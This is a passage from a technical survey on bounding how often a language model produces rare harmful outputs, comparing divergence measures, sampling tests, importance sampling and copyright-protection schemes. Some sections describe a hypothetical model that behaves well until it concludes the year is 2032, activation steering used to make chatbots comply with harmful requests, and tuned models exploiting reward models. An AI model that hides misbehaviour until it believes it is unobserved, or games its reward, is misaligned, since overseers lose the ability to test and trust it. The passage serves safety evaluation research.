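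The formula does not contain the length of a completion, whereas the KL bound of Xu and colleagues grows with that length. It also needs no prediction smoothing. Suppose a candidate gives zero probability to a text that P produces once in a trillion completions. Its KL divergence is infinite, but a billion samples would probably not include the text, so no theorem could guarantee a finite KL divergence from that much data. The missing text adds only 10⁻¹² to D², however. Foster and colleagues likewise remark that Hellinger distance allows guarantees even though log loss has no upper limit.

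If P sometimes produces the event, the bound becomes √Q(E) ≤ √P(E) + D. If P(E) and D² are both one in a million, this allows Q(E) to be as high as four in a million.

### When the true distribution is not on the list

The theorem assumes that training finds the candidate with the lowest loss. If the model's training loss is instead b nats per completion above that of the true distribution P, the same proof gives a bound on D² that is larger by b. For a one-in-a-million bound, training would therefore have to come within a millionth of a nat per completion of P's loss, which nobody knows.

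It also assumes that P is on the list, which is hard to believe for natural text. At best, some candidate is close to P, and training on log loss may not choose it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting error can grow with the length of the text. If the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from P is a, then for some lists log-loss training picks a model whose squared distance is of order a × L, up to a limit of order 1, where L is the number of tokens. For a = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1,000, the squared distance is around one in a thousand.

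A list of two models shows how this can happen:

- The better model matches P except on one rare kind of text, which P produces once in a million completions. There it gives every token a tenth of its true probability. Its D² is about 10⁻⁶ and it never produces E. But each of those rare texts costs it 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 extra nats, so its KL divergence is 0.0023.
- The worse model is the mixture from earlier with η = 0.002. It emits the bad completion once in 500 tries, but its KL divergence is only 0.0020.

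Given enough data, training on log loss will choose the mixture because its loss is lower, even though the mixture produces the harmful event and the other model doesn't.

Rohatgi and colleagues also ask whether a different training method would help. One known estimator limits the drop in accuracy to a constant factor at any sequence length L, but it requires a kind of optimization that is impractical for large models. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can still be less accurate by a factor of order L in the worst case. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant factor even for a simple class of models with fixed features. These are worst-case results, and the drop in accuracy may be smaller on ordinary text.

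The larger problem is that the best candidate is probably already far from P. If a divergence of 66 nats came from small, equal errors on 1,000 tokens, D² would be within a millionth of its maximum of 2. At that distance, the theorem would give no useful bound, no matter how large n is.

### Measuring the loss precisely

A developer can instead hold the model fixed and measure its log loss on fresh completions from P. The average over n completions has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss across completions.

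Suppose s is 100 nats. This is an assumption, but a moderate one. If the loss on single tokens varied by about 3 nats and the tokens were independent, the total over 1,000 tokens would vary by 95 nats, and real documents also differ in how hard they are to predict. For a standard error of 10⁻⁶ nats we need

100/√n = 10⁻⁶, so n = 10¹⁶ completions

That is 10¹⁹ tokens, and the error would still be as large as the divergence we are trying to detect. With 96 texts, the number of passages in the August 2026 test, the standard error would be about 10 nats.

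Even if the developer measured the average log loss perfectly, they would still need to know H(P) to within a millionth of a nat per completion, and current estimates of H(P) differ by hundreds of nats.

Most of the noise arises because some completions are much harder than others for any model to predict. If P were another language model whose probabilities we could compute, we could average ln [P(y)/Q(y)] directly, and both the difficulty of the text and the entropy would cancel. For two models whose probabilities are very close on every completion, the variance of this log ratio is about 2ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶, we would need about two million completions to get a standard error of 10⁻⁶. This could work when a developer trains a small model to copy a large one, but not for natural text.

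### Sampling the model

The cheapest method ignores P and looks at what the model writes. Draw n completions from Q and check each for the event. If Q(E) is q, the chance that all n are clean is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−qn)

For this to be at most 5% when q is one in a million, we need

n = ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million

If about three million independent completions contain no case of E, we can be 95% confident that Q(E) is below one in a million. More generally, n independent samples with no case of E give a bound of about 3/n. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about three million messages every 100 seconds in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues.

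The 95% confidence level means that a model whose true rate is one in a million or more will pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, which would also depend on how many of the tested models are unsafe. Requiring 14 million clean samples, less than five times the three million needed for 95% confidence, reduces the chance of a false pass to one in a million. A model with a true rate of one in ten million can still fail by bad luck, since three million samples will all be clean only 74% of the time. The tester can decide in advance to allow one failure among the samples, but the test then needs 4.7 million samples. Drawing more samples after each failure until the numbers look acceptable would invalidate the confidence level.

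| Method | Completions | Tokens | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | P among the candidates, and training that finds the lowest loss |
| Measuring the loss | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | H(P) to within 10⁻⁶ nats |
| Sampling the model | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁹ | A way to recognize the event |

Sampling from Q is over a billion times more efficient than measuring log loss on text from P, because text from P never contains the event and gives only indirect evidence about it. When Q(E) is one in a million, that evidence can be a difference of only 10⁻⁶ nats in a measurement that varies by 100 nats. Each sample from Q has a one-in-a-million chance of being the event, and a single confirmed case proves that Q(E) is above zero.

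A sampling test needs a judge that recognizes the event. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful completions, the number of samples needed rises from 3.0 to 3.7 million. If it never catches a certain kind, such as recipes written in code words, no number of samples will bound the probability of that kind. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless completion in 1,000 will also produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3.0 million samples, and someone has to read them all.

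The result also applies only to the model, sampling settings and prompt distribution tested, so the developer has to repeat the test after any further training. Like a loss bound, it is an average over prompts and can fail when the prompts change. Three million samples spread over a million different prompts give only three per prompt. A separate one-in-a-million bound for every prompt would take three million samples for each, or three trillion in total.

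### Estimating events too rare to sample

For a bound of one in a billion, the same test needs three billion clean completions. Estimating the probability q itself takes even more samples. The relative error after n samples is about 1/√(qn), so a relative error of 10% takes 100/q samples. For q = 10⁻⁹ that is 10¹¹ samples, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

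*Importance sampling* can need far fewer draws. It draws completions from a second model, the *proposal*, which produces the event much more often. Each harmful completion y counts as Q(y) divided by the proposal's probability for y, and each harmless one counts as zero. Suppose the event is a single completion with probability 10⁻⁶ under Q and 0.01 under the proposal. In 10,000 draws from the proposal, it appears about 100 times, each time with a weight of 10⁻⁴. The average over all draws is then about 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the event's probability under Q.

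The method is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every completion in E that Q can, but the estimate from a single run can be far off. Suppose the event consists of two completions, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ under Q, and the proposal gives the first probability 0.01 and the second 10⁻⁹. A run of 1,000 draws will nearly always contain about ten copies of the first and none of the second, so its estimate will be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. About one run in a million will contain the second completion, which has a weight of 500, and the estimate from that run will be about 0.5. The average over many runs is right, but almost every run gives an estimate that is too low, and you can't detect the error from that run's samples.

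The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) has a more ambitious goal, which is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic when nobody can find an input that makes it do so. It proposes looking inside the network. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, without any examples of a catastrophe. This assumes the features are independent, which might well be false for a model built to misbehave.

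One version of the approach approximates the activity in each layer of the network with a simpler distribution, chosen for its low KL divergence from the true one. The Alignment Research Center notes that this distribution may miss features that matter only in a catastrophe, because KL divergence is an average. The approach also needs a program that detects catastrophic outputs, which the center says it does not know how to build.

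In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could try to trigger the bad behavior by putting false dates on the news articles it reads, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. Someone who could find the check for the year inside the network would not have to fool the model.

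### The experiments on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts were random strings from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The models always output their most likely next token, and each event was a model outputting a particular token. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion), but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

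With so few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for such tokens, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Two kinds of importance sampling, which searched for prompts that trigger the token, did best. Among the methods that used the model's internal activity, the best one split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center likewise acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

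Two features of the design make these results less reliable at the lowest probabilities. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts yield only about four cases, so the reference value is uncertain by about half. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers for other tokens, partly because their score is infinite for an estimate of zero. Someone testing a real model would have no known answers to fit the curve to.

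*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) repeats the comparison without this adjustment, using the same models and range of probabilities and a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that triggered them. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

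The paper adds a method called *multilevel splitting*. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Each round estimates one fairly large conditional probability, and the final estimate is the product of these probabilities. If each round kept half the activations, 30 rounds would give a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, but more scattered from token to token. Some were much too low, which the paper attributes to a poor fit between the assumed distribution of activations and the real one.

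The better method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, splitting did best for the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with recombination for the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. On the score that Wu and Hilton used, for example, an estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. Underestimates are also the worse error in a safety test, since they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But a method that usually overestimates still doesn't guarantee a bound on the next event's probability.

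### Harmful answers from real chatbots

The experiments on small models varied the prompt and fixed the output rule. Angell and colleagues instead fix a prompt and estimate the probability that a chatbot's random answer is harmful, which is closer to the running example.

The study began by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five openly available chatbots with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

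To use fewer samples, they sampled from a modified version of each chatbot, called the proposal, which they made by *activation steering*. They compared the chatbot's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added the difference as it wrote, which made it more likely to comply. To keep the proposal close to the original, they could mix in the original's next-token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original chatbot but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

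Nobody has checked this method at one in a million. An event with that probability has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 plain samples, and the comparison left out every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. Even at a probability of 10⁻³, the plain samples narrow the true value only to between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the other language model that judges the answers makes mistakes.

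A low estimate for one wording of a question may not hold for another. For "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the chatbot Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, just under one in a million. Among 25 rewordings that asked for the same thing, the highest estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. Part of that gap may exist because the first estimate is too low, since importance sampling can easily miss ways for an event to happen. But plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

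### Why these are estimates and not guarantees

Among estimates checked against reliable reference values, Yang and colleagues' cover the rarest events. Angell and colleagues' method needs some harmful answers to build its proposal distribution, and for a very rare event there may be none. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to favor something related to the event, such as giving a certain word a higher probability, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original.

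The tests covered more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were that a given token appears somewhere in up to 50 tokens of text. The true probability of such an event can be estimated by sampling text normally and, for each sample, adding up the probabilities that the model gives the token at each position until it first appears. The average of this sum over samples equals the probability of the event, and every sample contributes something even if the token never appears. This gave reference values with errors of around 1%. The method is also useful for anyone worried about one specific token, but it doesn't extend to something like a poison recipe, which can take many forms.

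For token events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, a factor of about 16. If the same accuracy held for a harmful completion, a developer who wanted to keep its probability below one in a million would need an estimate below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That accuracy may well not hold, because Yang and colleagues gave the training a helpful signal for each event, and they warn that the weights in a sample cannot establish that the proposal covers event paths nobody has seen.

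No proposal can remove this limitation for events in general. For long texts, all completions can be divided into a million groups that each have a probability of almost exactly one in a million under Q, because each completion has a tiny probability. The proposal's probabilities for the groups also sum to one, so at least one group has a probability of one in a million or less under the proposal. If the harmful event might be that group, the tester needs about three million draws from the proposal to have a 95% chance of seeing it, just as with plain sampling. Importance sampling saves effort only when the tester has some idea of what the event looks like and how the model would produce it.

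## Which other measures of closeness do bound rare events?

Some measures of closeness average over the model's own text or take the worst case over all completions. A bound on one of these forces Q(E) to be small when P(E) is small enough. Log loss instead averages over text from the reference distribution P, so a completion that P almost never produces has little weight in the average. Low log loss does not imply that any of these other measures is small, so a developer has to bound them in another way.

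In most of what follows, the running example changes so that P produces the event once in a billion completions instead of never. If P(E) were exactly zero, a finite value of any of these measures would prove that Q(E) is zero too. But a model that ends in a softmax gives every completion some probability, so the measures would all be infinite for such a model.

### The KL divergence in the other direction

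KL(Q‖P) averages ln [Q(y)/P(y)] over text from the model. The grouping argument from the proof of Pinsker's inequality works here with the two distributions swapped, so kl(Q(E)‖P(E)) ≤ KL(Q‖P). Write K for KL(Q‖P), q for Q(E) and p for P(E). Expanding the left side gives

q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln[1/(1−p)] − h(q) ≤ K

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. The second term is never negative and h(q) is at most ln 2, so

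Q(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/P(E))

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this bound in bits, so ln 2 becomes 1. It also gives an example in which an event has probability 1/2 under Q and 1/n under P, and the bound approaches equality as n grows. When n is a billion, K is 9.67 nats and the formula gives 0.5, which matches the event's probability under Q.

When K is small, the ln 2 makes the bound loose. At K = 0.01 and P(E) = 10⁻⁹, it gives 3.4%, whereas solving kl(q‖p) = K exactly gives about 8 in 10,000. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) has a formula that comes much closer. Since (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)] is at least −q, the two-outcome inequality implies q ln[q/(e·p)] ≤ K. If q is at least e√(2p), the logarithm is at least half of ln(2/p). In nats, this means that

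Q(E) ≤ the larger of 2K / ln(2/P(E)) and e√(2P(E))

which is 9.3 in 10,000 for the same numbers.

With KL(P‖Q) = 0.01, the best possible bound was about 100 in 10,000, so the other direction gives a bound about 12 times tighter. But the bound falls only with the logarithm of P(E). With K = 0.01, P(E) would have to be around 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ for the bound to reach one in a million.

Developers control a divergence in this direction when they turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train the model to maximize its score from a reward model, which predicts human ratings, minus a penalty proportional to KL(tuned model‖original model). The original model takes the place of P, and its probabilities are computable, so developers can estimate the divergence from samples.

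*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a tuned model can make one rare output much more likely while incurring only a small KL penalty. If the original model produces a text with probability p and the tuned model produces it with a much larger but still small probability a, the KL divergence is about a ln(a/p). Raising the probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000 therefore gives a divergence of about 0.001 nats. Even for a text with a log-probability of −1,340 nats, which would never appear by chance, the divergence is only 13.35 nats if the tuned model writes it 1% of the time.

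Whether training would exploit this depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if its scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are not very rare, some tuned model has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The two open reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed, but others may not be.

### Rényi divergence

A measure that penalizes large values of Q/P more heavily gives a stronger event bound. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

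D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α−1) × ln Σ Q(y)^α P(y)^(1−α)

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) lists the main properties of Rényi divergence. The divergence never decreases as α grows, it adds up over independent parts, and summarizing the data cannot raise it.

The event bound has a short proof. The sum in the definition is the average of (Q/P)^α over text from P. Within E, the average ratio is Q(E)/P(E), and because x^α is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of the α-th power is at least the α-th power of the average. So the completions in E alone contribute at least P(E) × [Q(E)/P(E)]^α, and this cannot exceed the whole sum, which is e^((α−1)D). Rearranging gives

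Q(E) ≤ (e^D × P(E))^((α−1)/α)

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this property "probability preservation". At D = 0.01 and P(E) = 10⁻⁹, the property limits Q(E) to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for α = 2 and to 8 × 10⁻⁹ for α = 10.

The best order is often somewhere in the middle, because a larger α brings the exponent closer to 1 but also increases D. Suppose P and Q are two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centers are 1 apart, so that D is α/2, and E is the tail of P with probability 10⁻⁹ on the side toward Q. The bound on Q(E) is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ for α = 2, falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ near α = 6.4, and rises to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 20. The true value of Q(E) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For the same pair, KL(Q‖P) is 0.5 nats, which by itself would allow Q(E) to be 3%.

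A Rényi bound also gives a multiplicative bound with a small additive slack. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that for any δ between 0 and 1,

Q(E) ≤ e^(D + ln(1/δ)/(α−1)) × P(E) + δ

To see why, compare the Rényi bound with δ. If the bound is below δ, there is nothing more to prove. If it is above δ, then (e^D × P(E))^(−1/α) is at most δ^(−1/(α−1)), and multiplying both sides by e^D × P(E) gives the first term. With α = 10, D = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, every event satisfies Q(E) ≤ 10.1 × P(E) + 10⁻⁹. We can choose δ freely, but a smaller δ raises the factor multiplying P(E).

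### Maximum divergence

Letting α grow without limit gives the *maximum divergence*, the largest value of ln [Q(y)/P(y)] over all completions. If it is k, then Q(y) ≤ e^k × P(y) for every y, and adding this up over the completions in E gives

Q(E) ≤ e^k × P(E)

This bound is multiplicative, so at k = 0.01, an event that P produces once in a billion completions has a probability of at most 1.01 in a billion under Q. Even k = 6.9, which allows a factor of about 1,000, would keep that event within the one-in-a-million target.

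A limit on the ratio of Q's probability to P's for every next token also limits that ratio for completions. If the ratio is never more than e^0.01 for a single token, it is at most e^10, or about 22,000, for a completion of 1,000 tokens.

The table compares the measures, with exact limits for P(E) = 10⁻⁹ in the second and third columns. The last column is for a mixture model that follows P 99% of the time and otherwise emits one bad completion. P gives that completion a log-probability of −2,000 nats, which is ordinary for 1,000 tokens of text.

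| Measure | Largest Q(E) if the measure is 0.01 nats | Largest value that ensures Q(E) ≤ 10⁻⁶ | Value for the mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.00995 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00079 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 1,991 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 | 1,995 |
| Maximum divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 1,995 |

The mixture's log loss is 0.01 nats above the entropy, but its maximum divergence is nearly 2,000 nats. If P never produced the bad completion, the last four entries would be infinite, however rarely the model produced it. So no bound on average log loss, even a billionth of a nat, implies a finite value for any of those entries.

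Allowing both a multiplicative factor and an additive slack doesn't help either. Sason defines E_γ, which equals the largest value of Q(U) − γP(U) over all events U. It is therefore the smallest slack for which Q(U) ≤ γP(U) + slack holds for every event, and at γ = 1 it is the total variation distance. If Q is a mixture that emits the bad completion with probability η and P never emits it, this slack is η at γ = 1 and still η at γ = 1,000,000.

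A maximum divergence also can't be checked directly for natural text, because that requires P's probability for every completion the model might write. But if the reference is another model, its probabilities can be computed, and a developer can design the sampling procedure to guarantee the bound.

### Staying close to a safe model

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, do this for copyright. For each protected work C, they take a "safe" model that trained without access to C. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every such work, its maximum divergence from the safe model is at most k bits. The event that its output is substantially similar to C then satisfies

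Q(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(E | x)

This covers each prompt separately, so a small average cannot hide a few bad prompts.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. Call the models q₁ and q₂. For any work, at least one of the two is safe. The combined model gives each completion a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y | x) and q₂(y | x). As in the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the smaller values add up to 1 − TV, so the combined model divides by that number and

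Q(E | x) ≤ safe(E | x) / (1 − TV(q₁, q₂))

A large total variation distance (TV) is much less harmful here than in Pinsker's inequality. The combined model can give the event at most twice the safe model's probability if TV is 0.5, and at most 100 times that probability if TV is 0.99.

For example, suppose two models are trained on separate halves of the data. Each recites a memorized work from its own half 50% of the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution that contains neither work. For each memorized work, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero, so the combined model never recites either one.

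There are too many completions to compute the minimum over all of them. A second method samples a completion y from any model p and accepts it only if p(y | x) is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model. Otherwise it samples again. If the method accepts a share ν of samples, the factor in the bound is 2^k/ν. With k = 10 and half the samples accepted, the factor is 2,048, and each answer takes two samples on average.

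Vyas and colleagues also have a version based on the KL divergence of the model from the safe model. It requires an extra assumption, that the log ratio of the two probabilities stays within a fraction s of its average except with probability δ over the model's output. Then

Q(E | x) ≤ 2^((1+s)k) × safe(E | x) + δ

The completions with a larger ratio have a total probability of at most δ, and the multiplicative bound applies to all the others. The bound on an event's probability therefore again includes an additive term, δ, which must be below one in a million to give a bound of one in a million.

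All these bounds are useful only if the safe model itself rarely produces the unwanted output. Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's chance of reproducing a long work it has never seen to shrink exponentially with its length, since that would take a great coincidence. A poison recipe is different because it can be worded in many ways, and a model might work one out from general chemistry without having read any. Using this method against dangerous instructions would require separate evidence that the safe model rarely gives them.

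### Prompts that defeat the bound

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) proves that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. One counterexample concerns the method that combines two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each text. Suppose training stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. If a user enters that description, the model that trained on the work returns the work with certainty. The other model gives the same text a tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹². The smaller probability is then 10⁻¹² for that text and zero for everything else. Dividing by the total, also 10⁻¹², raises the work's probability to 1, so the combined model outputs the work every time.

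The theorem still holds in this case, but its guarantee is vacuous on the prompt where the user needs it. The total variation distance is 1 − 10⁻¹², so the permitted factor is a trillion and the bound on the event's probability is 1. Vyas and colleagues' construction sets no single limit on k that holds for all prompts.

The other counterexample has a fixed limit, which can be as small as you like. The safe model produces heads or tails with equal probability, and the near access-free model differs from it slightly in a way that depends on the training data. With k = 0.01 bits, for instance, prompt i could produce heads with probability 0.5035 if the i-th bit of the data is 1, and tails with that probability if it is 0. A user can identify one bit with 99.9% confidence by repeating its prompt about 200,000 times, and can recover the whole dataset by doing this for every bit.

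How much the multiplicative bound limits harm depends on what counts as the event. If the event is a harmful completion, the bound holds on every query, so the expected number of harmful completions over 1,000 queries is at most 1,000 times the bound. If the harm comes from information that a user pieces together from many answers, the event involves all of those answers, and the permitted factor grows from 2^k to as much as 2^(kn) for n queries.

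Aloni Cohen proposes to get around this with *differential privacy*, which applies a maximum divergence to the training process instead of to a single answer. Changing one training document can multiply the probability of any resulting model by at most e^ρ, for a chosen ρ. A conversation of any length depends on the data only through the model, so the same factor applies to every event in it. If each protected work appears in at most one training document, a user's chance of copying any of N works is at most about e^ρ × N times the chance with a model that never saw the work. For ρ = 5 and 200,000 works, this factor is 30 million. To guarantee a risk below one in a million, the chance of copying with a model that never saw the work would have to be less than about 3 in 10¹⁴. Cohen calls the result mostly of theoretical interest because the factor grows with N.

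### Abstaining instead of rescaling

The lookup-table example fails at the step where the combined model divides by a tiny total. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that sometimes returns no answer instead. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without specifying which. In each round, it samples a completion from a randomly chosen model. The probability of accepting that completion is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If no completion is accepted in R rounds, the method abstains.

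The event bound follows from multiplying the two steps. The chance that a given round returns a completion y is the average of the s smallest probabilities for y, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding up over the event and over the rounds gives

Q(E) ≤ R × (average probability of E under the safe models)

In the lookup-table example, with two models of which one is safe and R = 10, the method recites the work with probability at most 10⁻¹¹ and otherwise abstains. If the two models instead have a total variation distance of 0.5, each round succeeds half the time, so the method abstains on about one prompt in 1,000. The probability bound holds on every prompt, whatever the distance between the models, as long as the assumed number of models are safe on that prompt. If all the models learned the same recipe from the same websites, that assumption fails and the method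 will readily return the recipe.

### Asking for help

An imitator that learns from a person, called the demonstrator, can ask that person instead of abstaining. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) analyzes an imitator that starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, where the weights add up to 1. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator choose an action.

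At each step the imitator ranks its models from highest weight to lowest and keeps each model whose weight is at least λ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then sets the probability of each action to the lowest that any kept model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, if it keeps two models, and one gives "send" 0.7 and "wait" 0.3 while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator sends with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1.

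Let P be the demonstrator's behavior when acting alone and Q the behavior when the imitator runs. If the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. When the steps where the imitator asks are included, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator. So an action the demonstrator never takes doesn't happen, and other actions become at most slightly more likely when θ is small.

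The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The true demonstrator must be on the list. The environment and the demonstrator must react in the same way to an action whoever chose it. And λ must be well below w, the true demonstrator's starting weight. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true demonstrator from the kept models is then at most λ/w. For an event with P(E) = 0, as in the original running example, it follows that

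Q(E) ≤ λ/w

This is an additive slack too, but the developer can make it one in a million by setting λ to a millionth of w.

For events that the demonstrator sometimes causes, the theorem is more complicated. Let A be the number of possible actions, and define

s = A × (24/w + 12) / λ³

For an event E in the first t steps, let X = t²s / (27P(E)). The probability that E happens and the true demonstrator stays among the kept models throughout is at most

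t²s / [ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3))]³

The total bound on Q(E) is this expression plus λ/w. As P(E) shrinks, the expression goes to zero, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/P(E)))³.

The same s limits how often the imitator asks, because the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s. The imitator may therefore ask forever, but less and less often. Suppose there are only two actions, w is 0.01 and λ is a millionth of w. Then s is about 5 × 10²⁷, and the theorem allows up to 5 × 10³⁰ steps at which the imitator asks with probability 0.1 or more. At these settings, the event bound is vacuous except for events with probability zero. For t = 1,000, the expression falls to one in a million only when ln(1/P(E)) is at least about 1.7 × 10¹³, whereas ln(1/P(E)) is around 2,000 for a particular text of 1,000 tokens.

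The imitator may need far fewer queries than the theorem permits. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, it chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating and λ = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit because of unsuitable restaurants. The theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ for this simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. However, the simulation satisfied the assumption that the true demonstrator is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. They also give no general advice on estimating w, which the developer needs for choosing λ.

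The cautious probabilities can also be used in the training penalty that Kwa and colleagues examined. A developer may want to keep a tuned model close to a trusted demonstrator but have only an imitation to compare it with. An ordinary imitation gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, because it can't rule them out, and training can exploit those possibilities with little penalty. If the developer instead uses the cautious probabilities, which are underestimates, every log ratio in the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the demonstrator's true probabilities, so a limit on the penalty also limits KL(tuned model‖demonstrator). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that this works for a small enough λ, but describes the imitator as intractable and notes that the continuing need for human help may be a serious drawback.

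### The coverage profile

The safe-model methods and the imitator all limit how far Q can rise above some reference. Ordinary training on log loss instead limits how often the opposite ratio, P(y | x)/Q(y | x), is large on text from P. Chen and colleagues call the share of text from P with P(y | x) ≥ N × Q(y | x) the *coverage profile* of the model at N. By the earlier bound, this share is at most ε/(ln N − 1). They are interested in drawing N answers from a model and keeping the best one. If a good answer is N times rarer under the model than in the source, finding it takes about N times as many draws.

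For some pairs of distributions the bound is tight up to constants, but it can be far too pessimistic about trained models. KL divergence grows with the length of the text, even in very simple model families, but the coverage profile does not have to. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with answers of different lengths, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to length and the coverage profile hardly changed. They also prove a bound for the case where P is on a list of M candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the lowest loss on n training examples has a coverage profile of at most a constant times ln(M/δ)/n, which has no factor for length.

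KL divergence can be infinite even when the coverage profile is small. Suppose P produces a rare token with probability 0.001, and a training set of 100 examples doesn't contain it. The model with the lowest training loss gives the token probability zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. But the model gives too little probability to only 0.1% of the text from P, so the coverage profile is 0.001 for every large N.

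The ratio doesn't bound the probability of harmful completions, though, because it is large only where the model gives a completion much less probability than P does. If a model emits a bad completion 99% of the time and follows P otherwise, every completion P produces has exactly one hundredth of its probability under P, so the coverage profile is zero for every N above 100. This model will probably work well if you draw several hundred answers and keep the best, even though almost all of the answers are the bad completion.

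Swapping the two distributions gives a quantity that does bound rare events. Let c be the share of the *model's* completions with Q(y) ≥ N × P(y). Every completion in E either belongs to that share or has less than N times its probability under P, so

Q(E) ≤ N × P(E) + c

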